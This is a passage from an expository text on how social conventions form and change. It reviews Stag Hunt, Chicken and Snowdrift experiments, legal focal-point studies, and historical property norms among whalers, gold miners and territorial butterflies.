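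| Hunting stag alone | Hunting hare while the other hunts stag | Tipping point | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 20 | 65 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Stag hunting becomes less common as the tipping point rises, and the relationship strengthens with experience. But people don't always choose the risk-dominant action, which would mean everyone hunting stag when the tipping point was below 0.5 and nobody doing so when it was above. After 15 rounds, more people hunted stag at a tipping point of 0.80 than at 0.47. In the game with a tipping point of 0.43, one session ended up with more than 90% hunting stag and another with fewer than 20%.

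Risk aversion does not explain these exceptions. In a second version, points raised a player's chance of winning a fixed $35 prize, so a risk-averse player had no reason to prefer a safe number of points. By the last round, behaviour did not differ significantly from the first version in any of the 16 games.

Whether students played one game or many mattered much more. When another 68 students played only the game with a tipping point of 0.62, stag hunting rose to a high level with experience instead of falling to 20%, as it had when students played 16 games. To test whether 16 games were too complicated, Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students one game with five choices instead of two, but these students behaved much like those with two. There was some evidence that the other games influenced how people played each one. In the first round, people hunted stag more often in a game if stag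 was less risky in the games next to it on the screen.

The size of the tipping point is thus a better guide than whether it is above or below 1/2, but neither is enough to predict what a particular group will do. A field study would have the same difficulty, and its measures of the payoffs would be much less accurate.

### Carrying a convention to a new game

Outside the laboratory, people seldom play exactly the same game twice. Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) therefore had groups play a long series of similar Stag Hunts whose payoffs and labels kept changing. In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) repeated the experiment with 12 groups of eight students at Florida State University. Each student played 75 games with the other seven in turn.

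A shared stag was worth 370 points, hunting it alone was worth 0, and a hare was worth a random number from 1 to 369. Every outcome also included the same small bonus. The hare's random value made the tipping point equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The computer also switched the positions of the two choices at random, so nobody could succeed by always picking the top row.

Over the last 15 games, people in eight of the 12 groups hunted stag at least 80% of the time, and in four groups they always did. No group adopted the rule of choosing whichever action was risk dominant, and none settled on hunting hare. The same result surprised researchers in 2000, because most had expected repeated play to favour the risk-dominant choice.

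These groups started well, with an average of 85% hunting stag in the first 15 games. Unlike the Brown students, they also played one game at a time, against the same seven people. A group like this can adopt a single rule, such as "go for the best joint outcome", and apply it even when hunting hare looks tempting. The Brown students saw 16 games side by side, which encouraged them to treat each one differently.

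Cooper once bet Van Huyck $5 that the rule would fail in a game where the lowest effort decides everyone's payoff. As Cooper predicted, two groups of eight that had learned to hunt stag ended up making the safe choice. If each person follows the rule with probability 0.8, one partner will probably follow it, but there is only a 21% chance that seven others all will.

In a less demanding test, each player's payoff depended on the lowest number chosen by the others in some rounds, the second lowest in other rounds, and so on up to the highest. Groups that had first played the Stag Hunts chose higher numbers than groups that had not, especially if they had settled on the stag. This supports Sugden's claim that conventions spread by analogy, even between games that look different. But Cooper and Van Huyck also cite an experiment by John Duffy and Dietmar Fehr in which a principle learned in one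 game did not carry over to another.

### Talking before the hunt

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues used a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of 4/5. Without communication, nearly everyone came to choose hare. When one player in each pair could first make a non-binding announcement of their choice, both chose stag in just over half the pairs. When both players could make announcements, about nine in ten pairs did so.

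Robert Aumann argued that players' announcements of what they plan to hunt should carry little information in some Stag Hunts. Suppose a hare is worth 85 if the other person hunts stag and 60 if not. Someone who plans to hunt hare gains if the other person hunts stag, so hare hunters and stag hunters both have a reason to announce "stag". With the payoffs used here, a hare is worth 3 either way, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Experiments testing Aumann's argument have given mixed results.

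Communication helps to explain why real groups may do better than students in experiments who cannot talk to each other. People in villages and firms usually can talk, so experiments without communication are a limited guide to how they behave. But when a large group's result depends on the member who does the least, everyone has to be convinced, whereas two people who exchange promises need to convince only each other.

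### How a new convention forms

In the Stag Hunt, one convention is better than the other, but many conventions are no better or worse than their alternatives. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) studied how groups settle on a convention when the options are equally good. In each round, the computer paired participants who were neighbours in an online network, and both typed a name for a photograph of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they differed. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how many people were taking part.

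One name became dominant when people could meet anyone in the group, but different names became established in different parts of the network when each person had only a few fixed neighbours. Nobody was trying to get the whole group to agree, so this is spontaneous order in a strict sense. The split networks also match Young's prediction of local conformity and global diversity. But the participants did not disagree about which name was best, so the result is little evidence about conventions for Chicken.

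Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, adapted a touch-screen game in which captive baboons had developed conventions. Pairs of people saw two colours at a time and had to choose the same one, and they came to follow an arbitrary ranking of the colours. People who knew more about the task, or could see their partner's screen, took longer to settle on a ranking.

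Mohan and Biro then paired experienced players with newcomers. The new pairs formed conventions faster, but did not reproduce the experienced player's old ranking. The experienced players seem to have carried over knowledge of how to coordinate rather than the convention itself. Each newcomer met only one experienced player, whereas a newcomer to a village meets many people who already follow the same rule.

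### Replacing an old convention

People may all want a change and still not make it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, a review of the field, points out that the first to change often suffer for it, even when everyone has reasons to follow. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem in experiments.

A temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006) started groups in a lowest-effort game with payoffs that made coordination difficult, then raised the reward for coordinating. When they restored the original payoffs, effort did not fall back to its old level. This resembles the model of Lütz and colleagues, in which a better contract survives after the incentive ends. In the Texas groups, by contrast, effort collapsed when its cost returned. Brandts and Cooper's groups had only four members, which probably helped.

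Groups can also learn to coordinate efficiently by starting small. Roberto Weber (2006) began with small groups, which usually coordinate well, and added members gradually. The groups continued to coordinate efficiently as they grew. Letting people choose their partners also raises effort in this kind of game, as one would expect from Skyrms's models.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues studied how a minority can change an established convention. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups, which first agreed on a name for a face. Participants working for the experimenters then began to use a different name and stuck to it. These minorities made up about 15% to 35% of their groups. Those that made up roughly 25% or more converted the rest of the group, while smaller ones failed.

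When both names are equally good, the best choice is the one that more than half the others use. A committed quarter is still enough to change the name because people judge from a few recent encounters. Suppose the uncommitted members use whichever name most of their last five partners used. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, about 10% of the uncommitted members will at first have met it in at least three of their last five encounters. Once they switch, the share of uncommitted members using the new name rises to 20%, then 32%, then 48%, and soon everyone has switched. If only 15% of the group is committed, that share stalls at about 6%.

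With these assumptions the threshold is about one sixth, and it rises towards one half if people take more encounters into account, so 25% is not a universal threshold. The threshold also varied widely among the language models tested by Flint Ashery and colleagues. It should be higher when people lose something by switching, as hare hunters do when they hunt stag too early.

*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, 2021) examined groups that kept a harmful norm. People's preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, but anyone who departed from it paid a penalty for being different. A model in which people switch when the benefit outweighs the expected penalty correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm.

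Many groups kept the norm long after change would have benefited them. This happened even when members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups did abandon the norm when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The first people to abandon the norm tended to tolerate risk better and to dislike conforming. This finding is some of the evidence Bergin and Lipman asked for on why people depart from a convention, and it suggests that the first departures are often deliberate.

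The two experiments are compatible because Centola's committed minority ignored its losses, whereas Andreoni's participants had to bear theirs. In most real cases, the first people to change also have to bear their losses.

### Comparing people with the long-run theory

The large groups in Texas ended up at the lowest effort, as the long-run theory predicts. If 15 people all choose the highest effort, one mistake gives the other 14 a reason to choose less. If all choose the lowest, 14 of them would have to choose more at the same time to give the last person a reason to follow. But rare mistakes did not cause the fall in effort, because the students chose a wide range of efforts in the first round and most groups never had a high-effort convention to lose.

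Players in two-person Stag Hunts hunted stag more often than the theory predicts. With a tipping point of 3/4, the theory predicts hare, but more than half the players were still hunting stag after eight rounds. In the series of changing games, most groups settled on stag. People seem to start out somewhat expecting others to try for the better outcome, whereas in the theory the starting point doesn't matter in the long run.

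A session lasting an hour or two cannot show whether such groups would eventually switch. In a group of eight where each person responds to what the other seven did last, with a tipping point of 3/4, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to upset the stag convention, but the hare convention takes seven. If only six people hunt stag by mistake, each of them sees just five others doing so and goes back to hare. If each person errs 1% of the time, two or more err together about once in 370 rounds, so a session of 75 rounds has only an 18% chance of including such a round. Seven or more err together about once in 13 trillion rounds.

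Raising the error rate would make conventions change sooner, but the theory's most precise predictions are about what happens as errors become very rare. Experimenters can therefore test parts of the theory, such as whether people respond to recent play and how often they deviate from that response, much more easily than they can test these predictions.

Longer experiments can still correct some false impressions. Behaviour that had looked settled in a market game of about 50 rounds proved temporary when players went through 1,200 four-second rounds. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) followed groups for 30 days as the risk of a shared loss changed. Higher risk led to stronger norms of cooperation, which were harder to erode when the risk later changed. A month is long enough for people to form views about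 what they ought to do, but very short compared with the centuries that foot binding lasted.

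## Laboratory experiments on Chicken and Snowdrift

For Chicken, evolutionary theory predicts that the outcome depends on who plays whom. If everyone in a single population plays everyone else, they should stay at the mixed equilibrium, where crashes are common. If two populations play only against each other, one population should come to hold out and the other to yield. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested both predictions on the same people with the same payoffs.

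If one player held out and the other yielded, the first earned 15 points and the second earned 3. If both yielded, each earned 9, and if both held out, they earned nothing. Adding 1 to each of the Chicken payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1 and then tripling the results gives these payoffs, so the mixed equilibrium is the same, with one third yielding.

Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and one had ten. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave each student a random starting choice, and students could then switch whenever they liked while watching their earnings change. In ten of the periods, each student played against all the others at once and earned the average payoff. In the other ten, the computer split the students into two fixed groups, and each student played only against members of the other group. Students knew about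 both arrangements but not which one was in use.

| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Share holding out | About 67% (theory: 67%) | About 58% (theory: 50%) |
| Gap between the groups in the share holding out | 23 points (chance alone: 21) | 60 points (theory: 100) |
| Earnings, as a share of the most possible | 55% (theory: 56%) | 77% (theory: 100%) |

In the single population, the share of students holding out reached the predicted level within seconds. Most students seem to have mostly stuck to one choice instead of mixing the two, which fits Doebeli and Hauert's interpretation of the equilibrium as the share of the population making each choice.

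The two groups' behavior diverged, but not completely. On average, about one person in the group that mostly held out was yielding, and one or two in the other group were holding out. The group that mostly yielded may have had more exceptions because its members gained less by yielding than the other group's members gained by holding out. If five of six opponents hold out, yielding earns 4 points and holding out earns 2.5. If only a quarter of opponents hold out, holding out earns 11.25 and yielding earns 7.5.

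Envy could also have kept people from yielding. When one player yields and the other holds out, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 15. If each point of that gap bothers a player as much as losing a quarter of a point, they would be just as happy to crash. If it bothers them more, they are in effect playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Holding out rose sharply at the start of the two-population periods, which Oprea and colleagues thought might be a vendetta between the groups. But it faded within the two minutes, so envy was apparently too weak or too rare to prevent the split.

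Each group's past also mattered. When the random starting choices clearly favoured the same group holding out as in the previous period, the old pattern returned about 90% of the time. When they clearly favoured the other group holding out, the old pattern and its reverse were about equally likely. Oprea and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to precedent, because one group may have contained more aggressive people.

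The experiment is strong evidence that people who adjust to their payoffs can reach an unequal division without planning it. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because the students could not see which group they were in and so could not follow a rule based on it. They also kept the same role throughout, whereas drivers sometimes arrive first and sometimes second.

The split also takes time to develop. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, with 10 to 16 rounds, two-population groups came within one player of a complete split in only 14% of cases. Van Huyck and colleagues found only weak signs of a split in a related game with up to 70 rounds. People who dispute a boundary once in a lifetime don't get enough practice to develop one, though drivers at a busy bridge may.

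Later experiments varied other features of the game. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) found that, without an outside signal, Chicken players came close to an outcome where one side yields in some versions of the game but colluded in others. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq studied two populations competing for a scarce resource and reported that differences in strength need not make agreement harder. This is compatible with Knight's view that power helps to settle which rule people follow.

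### Snowdrift against the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kümmerli and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, had people play repeated games of Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found more cooperation in Snowdrift. The payoffs were:

| Game | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 |

In a single round of either game, defecting against a cooperator earns 100 more than cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 100 more than defecting in Snowdrift but 100 less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra cooperation in Snowdrift therefore probably came from people's willingness to do the work when their partner would not. A larger reward for mutual cooperation cannot explain it, because mutual cooperation was worth less in Snowdrift.

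Researchers cannot tell from the cooperation rate whether players found a rule for who shovels. Two partners who always shovel together earn 200 each per round, and two who take turns average the same, since (300 + 100)/2 = 200. The pair taking turns cooperates half as often, although it has solved the problem equally well.

In a 2007 news report, *'Snowdrift' game tops 'Prisoner's Dilemma' in explaining cooperation*, Kümmerli said that many natural cases of cooperation are much more like Snowdrift than like the Prisoner's Dilemma. This may be true, but a laboratory experiment cannot show how common each game is elsewhere, because its designers choose the payoffs.

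### Do people obey a traffic light?

In theory, a signal such as a traffic light solves Chicken. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with 192 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. The payoffs were T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0, and partners changed from round to round. Everyone played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without.

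Without recommendations, both players held out in 16% of games, exactly one yielded in 50% and both yielded in 34%. These overall figures are close to the 16%, 48% and 36% that the mixed equilibrium predicts, but the sessions differed. In nine of the 16, players in one role yielded more often than players in the other, as if a rule was starting to form.

In the other 20 rounds, which came first in half the sessions, each player received recommendations from one of four schemes. Players knew how often each combination of recommendations would occur and that they could ignore the advice.

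| Scheme | Average payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matches expected from mixed play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goes, one yields (a traffic light) | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| One goes, or both yield a third of the time | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| One goes, or both go a fifth of the time | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Both yield four fifths of the time, otherwise one goes | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The first three schemes are correlated equilibria, so anyone who expects the other player to obey should obey too. The last is not, because a player told to yield would do better by not yielding. People largely ignored it despite its high payoff, which suggests that they were not just trying to please the experimenters. They also largely ignored the third scheme, which is an equilibrium but leaves everyone worse off than mixed play does, so players also need to gain from a signal if they are to follow it.

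Even the traffic light worked far less well than in theory. Exactly one player yielded in 57% of games, up from 50%, and the average payoff rose only from 5.4 to 5.6. Players told to yield did so 78% of the time, but those told to go went only 57% of the time. Players lost money on average by ignoring the signal. Given how often others obeyed, a player told to go would have averaged 7.0 by going and 6.1 by yielding, while one told to yield would have averaged 4.7 by yielding and 3.9 by going.

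*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007) suggests that this reluctance comes mainly from doubt that a human partner will obey. Players in a similar game followed private recommendations about 80% of the time, and did so more often against robots that always obeyed. The difference remained even when another person received the robot's earnings, so concern about the other player's payoff cannot explain it.

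In most later experiments, people followed recommendations that formed an equilibrium and ignored those that did not. But real-world cues, such as who arrived first, do not specify an action. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) studied both signals that had no meaning at first and signals that named an action. They used Battle of the Sexes, in which neither player wants the other to break the rule, so their experiment does not address the resentment that a rule for Chicken can cause.

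### First possession

For theories of property, the most important cue is who got there first. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) built virtual worlds in which participants controlled characters that could gather and fight over food worth real money. They put ten people in each world and either spread the food evenly or clustered it in patches.

Whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight when food was in patches, but not when it was spread evenly, where costly fights were rare. This supports Hume's claim that ownership rules are a response to conflict over scarce goods. It also partly answers the objection that participants bring property norms from home. People in both worlds presumably knew about "first come, first served", so that norm alone cannot explain why arriving first mattered in only one of them.

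Prior norms are a greater problem when we try to explain why the owner wins instead of the newcomer. In *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, a Hawk-Dove experiment, players used possession to coordinate only on the rule that the owner keeps the resource. If possession were just a label, the opposite rule, that the newcomer takes it, should have appeared too. Coordination was also highest when players had earned possession, although a label should work equally well however players get it.

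Players therefore seem to have treated possession partly as a claim to the prize. They could have learned this from living under property law, or inherited the attachment to possessions that Gintis describes. An experiment can hardly separate these explanations when its subjects are adults who have owned things all their lives. It also cannot rule out Foley and colleagues' result that agents without such a background would tend towards the newcomer-takes convention.

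### Spinners and leaders

McAdams and Janice Nadler, another legal scholar, tested whether a statement about who should yield can change behaviour when nobody enforces it. Their first experiment, reported in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler 2003), did not mention law. In it, 95 students played about nine rounds of Chicken, with a new partner each round. If one player held out and the other yielded, the first won $2 and the second got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both held out, each lost $1. In the mixed equilibrium, half the players yield.

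Some groups received no message. In others, a spinner pointed to one of the two outcomes in which exactly one player yields, or a fellow student wrote one of them on the blackboard. This student was either drawn at random or a top scorer in a quiz about a recent election. The researchers secretly told the student what to write, so that the messages matched the spinner's, and paid the student according to how many players complied. Players who received a message knew they could ignore it.

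Without a message, 51% of players' choices matched what the message would have recommended. Players followed the message 65% of the time when it came from the spinner, 74% with the random leader and 76% with the quiz winner. All three rates were significantly higher than the rate without a message. The quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the difference between the two leaders could be due to chance.

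Players complied more often with messages to yield than with messages to hold out. But they also yielded slightly more often without a message, and both kinds of message raised compliance by about the same amount. This helps coordination because a signal works best when one player yields and the other holds out.

Within an hour, the players also began to judge one another by the messages, even though a spinner had chosen them. On a seven-point scale of fairness, they gave an average of 5.3 to partners who made the recommended choice and 4.5 to those who did not. They objected much more to partners who held out after being told to yield than to those who yielded after being told to hold out. Sugden's theory of resentment predicts this difference, because only holding out harms the other player.

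### The disputed cat

McAdams and Nadler later replaced the spinner with a legal rule (*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, 2008). Participants imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and that a stranger called Morgan had then bought it in good faith. A third person looking after the cat asked both claimants to write down, without consulting each other, whether they insisted on having it or gave in.

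Some participants read a story with the structure of Chicken. If both claimants insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter, which might have it destroyed. Others read a Prisoner's Dilemma version, in which it would go to a responsible owner far away. The story put these dollar values on the outcomes:

| Outcome for the participant | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Insists, and Morgan gives in | 400 | 400 |
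| Both give in and can visit the cat | 100 | 100 |
| Gives in, and Morgan insists | 0 | 0 |
| Both insist | −200 | 50 |

In each version, some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case. The rest read that, under an old ruling, the cat belonged to Morgan. Everyone also read that a lawsuit would cost too much and that the police and courts would do nothing.

McAdams and Nadler analysed answers from 361 people, after excluding 129 who failed at least one of three comprehension questions. In the Chicken story, the ruling significantly reduced the share who insisted, from 44% to 27%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share fell only from 66% to 64%. They reasoned that respect for law would affect choices in both games, while a focal point could matter only in Chicken, where the best choice depends on what Morgan is likely to do. They therefore attributed the extra fall of 15 percentage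 points in Chicken to the law's power as a focal point.

The two results are weaker evidence for that extra fall than they appear, because finding a significant effect in one game but not in another does not establish that the effects differ. McAdams and Nadler tested the difference directly and got a p-value of 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They attributed this to too small a sample, which may be right, but a larger sample could also have shown a smaller difference.

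The comparison is also valid only if respect for law would have the same influence in both games. Suppose a participant thinks Morgan is equally likely to insist or give in. In Chicken, insisting is worth 100 on average and giving in is worth 50, so a respect for law worth more than 50 would change the decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, insisting is worth 225 and giving in is worth 50, so respect for law would have to be worth more than 175. Someone who valued obeying a court at 100 would therefore give in only in Chicken, even with the same expectation of Morgan in both games. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask participants what they expected Morgan to do.

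Fairness also changed the payoffs for some people. The 97 participants who said they had chosen what was deserved paid almost no attention to the ruling or the danger to the cat. For them, insisting seems to have been the best choice whatever Morgan did. The ruling had its intended effect on people who said they were calculating the best outcome and on those who put the cat first.

### A default rule in a contract

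McAdams and Nadler's second experiment gives clearer statistical support, but it used Battle of the Sexes. Ninety-two law students imagined negotiating a contract with only the remedy for breach left to settle. Each student preferred one remedy, and the other party preferred another. Both would write down a final proposal, and they would have a contract only if the proposals matched.

For some students, the other party's preferred remedy was the legal default, which applied if the contract didn't specify a remedy. When both parties preferred a contract with either remedy to no contract, this default reduced the share insisting on their own remedy from 72% to 42%. In a comparison game, where each party preferred no contract to one with the other's remedy, the share fell from 90% to 78%. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

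In the comparison game, which McAdams and Nadler call a Prisoner's Dilemma, insisting is best whatever the other party does, and this is the feature that matters for the test. The game differs from a true Prisoner's Dilemma in that if both parties gave in, their proposals would still not match and they would have no contract.

The table compares the legal statements with the other signals.

| Signal | Game | Made the indicated choice without the signal | Made it with the signal |
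|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner | Chicken, for money | 51% | 65% |
| Random leader | Chicken, for money | 51% | 74% |
| Quiz winner | Chicken, for money | 51% | 76% |
| Court ruling | Chicken, imagined | 56% | 73% |
| Default rule | Battle of the Sexes, imagined | 28% | 58% |

The court ruling changed behaviour by 17 percentage points, slightly more than the spinner and less than either leader. The studies used different people, payoffs and stories, so the figures can't be used to rank the signals, but they give no sign that a legal statement is an unusually powerful focal point. McAdams and Nadler deliberately chose disputes in which the law would have little legitimacy. Nadler (2017) later argued that group identity shapes how people respond to law, and group identity is absent from an anonymous dispute with an imaginary stranger.

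The legal experiments also tested only the side that the law disfavoured. Nobody played Morgan, whom the law favoured, so the experiments don't show whether people with the law on their side would have insisted more confidently. This matters because the players who hesitated in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment were mainly those told to go.

Higher stakes could make that hesitation worse. With the standard Chicken payoffs, a driver with the right of way should go if the chance that the other will yield is above 1/3, and the compliance rates in these experiments are well above that. But if each driver lost 10 in a crash instead of 1, that chance would have to exceed 5/6, higher than any of those rates. The driver without the right of way would also have more reason to yield. A signal that works when only a few dollars are at stake might leave both drivers waiting at a real bridge, unless they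 had already learned to trust it.

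## Field and historical evidence

Players in the experiments could see their payoffs. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only what people do and have to work out from that which game people are playing. They have tried this most often with rules about ownership.

### Driftwood and parking spaces

In the Yorkshire village that Sugden describes, whoever first reached a stretch of shore after high tide could gather driftwood there without interference. The gatherer piled the wood above the tide line and put two stones on top of each pile. The pile then belonged to the gatherer, but anyone could take it if it was still there after two more high tides, or about a day.

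Sugden explains the rule as a solution to Chicken in which the first to arrive is the owner. This fits two people who meet on the beach and might fight over the same wood, but it fits less well once the owner has gone home and left the pile unguarded. Suppose that taking the pile is worth 4 to a thief who gets away with it and −1 to one who gets caught, while leaving it alone is worth 0. If the chance of getting caught is q, theft is worth 4 − 5q on average, so it is the better choice whenever q is below 80%.

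The legal scholar Carol Rose raises the same problem for property in general, and Crawford's *Property as Emergent Order* (2022) answers it with Sugden's argument about resentment. That argument may well explain why the villagers left the piles alone, but if it does, their payoffs included disapproval as well as wood and injuries.

Another explanation, proposed by Eswaran and Neary, is an evolved attachment to what one holds or makes. This would explain why people respect the piles, but not the two stones or the two-tide limit, since a gatherer's attachment to the wood presumably lasts longer than a day. Those details look more like local convention.

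In Chicago, someone who clears the snow from a kerbside parking space can reserve it with lawn furniture until the thaw. Crawford cites a report that anyone who tries this in New York will lose both the space and the furniture. An inherited respect for labour should be equally strong in both cities, so it cannot explain the difference. But the cities might also differ in how scarce parking is or how the authorities treat the furniture, so the contrast does not prove that the rule is arbitrary.

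### Who owns a struck whale?

Whalers had much more at stake. In court cases from the mid-nineteenth century, single whales were valued at over $2,000, when an average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. One ship's crew might harpoon a whale that escaped and was then killed by another's. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, identified three kinds of rule that whalers used to settle who owned it:

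| Rule | Where whalers used it | Who owned the whale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish, loose-fish | Mainly the British fishery off Greenland | The crew whose boat or ship was attached to it; if it broke free, anyone could take it |
| Iron holds the whale | Many American fisheries | The first crew to harpoon it, as long as they kept up the pursuit |
| Split ownership | The Galápagos and parts of the New England coast | The first crew to strike it and the crew or person who finally took it, in agreed shares |

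Ellickson argues that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that maximize their members' total wealth. Such rules limit wasted opportunities and the cost of settling disputes. Off Greenland, the British hunted right whales, which were slow and fairly docile, so a line usually held. Sperm whales were faster and fought harder, and crews often had to cut the line. American whalers also attached harpoons to floats called drogues, which tired the whale but left it unconnected to any boat. Under the fast-fish rule, another crew could have taken a whale with a drogue attached, so crews would have had less reason to strike it first.

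Sharing made sense where different people did different parts of the work. Near the Galápagos, sperm whales swam in large schools, and the first ship could attach drogues to as many whales as possible and leave other ships to kill them. The crew that attached the drogue and the crew that killed the whale each took half. On Cape Cod, hunters shot fast finback whales with explosive lances. The whales sank and washed up days later, and the hunter gave a small reward to whoever found one on the beach.

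Ellickson did not fit a two-by-two game to these rules. Chicken can explain why two crews would want some rule about who gives way, but it models only the dispute after the whale has been struck. The threat of a fight does not by itself explain why whalers never adopted a rule that let a second ship tie on a stronger line and pull the whale away, because that rule would also have settled who should yield. Ellickson's explanation is that under such a rule, crews would have waited for others to do the hard work.

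Whalers could enforce their rules informally because they knew one another. Many captains came from a few small ports, and 149 men from Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships by 1812. Crews also met at sea to exchange news, letters and supplies. Ellickson found only five reported American court cases about whales taken at sea, all from the Sea of Okhotsk. Most arose as the industry was declining, when captains may have had less reason to protect their reputations.

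Ellickson acknowledges that after-the-fact explanations can be "too pat". For example, whalers varied their rules by fishery rather than by species, although the theory might seem to predict one rule for sperm whales and another for right whales. They also hunted so many whales that they had to keep moving to more distant seas. *Navigating the Commons* estimates that this made American whaling substantially less efficient between 1820 and 1850. Ellickson replies that informal rules could not have enforced worldwide quotas, and that New Englanders may have gained by killing whales before competitors arrived. Both points are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, since whalers' rules could count as wealth-maximising whether or not they conserved whales.

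The historian Robert Deal doubts that the rules were as settled as Ellickson believed. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011), he studied testimony from two of the Okhotsk cases and concluded that whalers usually compromised according to what seemed honourable in the circumstances. They had general maxims, but even experienced captains often understood them poorly. In Deal's view, judges made these maxims look like agreed rules, and legal scholars then accepted the judges' account.

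Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* describes a dispute from 1812, when boats from the British ship *Resolution* went to help another ship, the *John*, catch a whale. The *John*'s harpoon came loose, and the *Resolution*'s crew took the whale. They insisted it was theirs, and under the fast-fish rule it was, but their captain, William Scoresby, thought honour required giving it to the *John*. His father was the *John*'s captain, which made the decision harder. The crew answered that the *John* would never have caught the whale anyway, an argument that fits the American rule.

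Trials are a biased sample, because crews who agreed about the rule had little reason to go to court. Deal's evidence therefore does not show that most encounters were as confused as those that reached court. But Scoresby's logbook, which is not a trial record, suggests that even a clear rule could start an argument about fairness.

Deal's work also challenges Ellickson's account of why the rules differed. According to *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, Americans already followed the iron-holds-the-whale rule by the middle of the eighteenth century, when they hunted bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic. British and American crews thus had different rules for similar whales, and the Americans kept theirs when they began hunting sperm whales off South America. One would expect this pattern from a convention that depends on precedent, although differences in equipment could also have contributed.

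### Claims in the California gold rush

The gold rush that began in 1848 is another standard example of property without a state. Miners in each district wrote a code that defined who could hold a claim, what rights it gave and how to transfer it. The economist John Umbeck documented these codes and treated them as contracts among the miners. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, objects that Umbeck assumed rational contracting without strategic behaviour. Miners who could cooperate well enough to write and enforce a code had already solved much of the problem.

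Krier distinguishes rules that people adopt by agreement from conventions that arise when their separate choices converge. The miners' codes belong mainly to the first type, because miners adopted them at public meetings. However, McDowell finds in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* that claim holders and claim jumpers followed strict rules from the beginning, and that miners codified these rules over time. So miners may have used the meetings partly to record conventions that already existed.

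McDowell describes the claims of 1848 and 1849 as barely more than rights of use, quite unlike the popular picture of a miner defending a permanent claim with a gun. Clay and Wright (2011), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, report that claim jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim. The codes allowed it when the previous holder was inactive. Clay and Wright find that the codes still controlled violence, which let miners concentrate on mining.

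The codes are therefore better described by the rule that an active holder keeps the claim and an inactive one loses it than by simple owner-keeps. This rule can also solve Chicken, provided both miners can tell whether the claim is active. But *Order Without Law*, an earlier paper by Clay and Wright, finds that giving equal attention to the rights of jumpers and holders led to chronic insecurity and litigation. The paper relates this balance to the economics of the gold rush. Miners were racing to find a few very valuable deposits, and a miner with a poor claim wanted to be able to move to a better one.

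Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, give more weight to the ideas miners brought with them, and argue that miners reached agreement through shared ideas such as equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. This resembles Sugden's view that conventions spread by analogy, but it also means the gold fields do not show how property could begin among people who have never known it. Not everyone benefited from these ideas, as American miners often drove Mexican, Chilean and Chinese miners off their claims.

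### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

Evidence from animals avoids one of these difficulties, because animals have no law or contracts to copy. Biologists have observed in many species that the resident of a territory usually wins, and for years their standard example was the speckled wood butterfly. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In *Territorial Defence in the Speckled Wood Butterfly* (1978), Nicholas Davies reported that when an intruder arrived, it and the resident spiralled upwards together for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

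Davies tested whether residents won because they were stronger. He removed a resident, waited for another male to settle in the patch and then released the original resident. The new resident won, even if it had been there only briefly. When Davies got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, both behaved as residents and their contest lasted about ten times as long as usual. These results closely match the owner-keeps rule in Chicken, including its prediction of a damaging conflict when both players think they are the owner.

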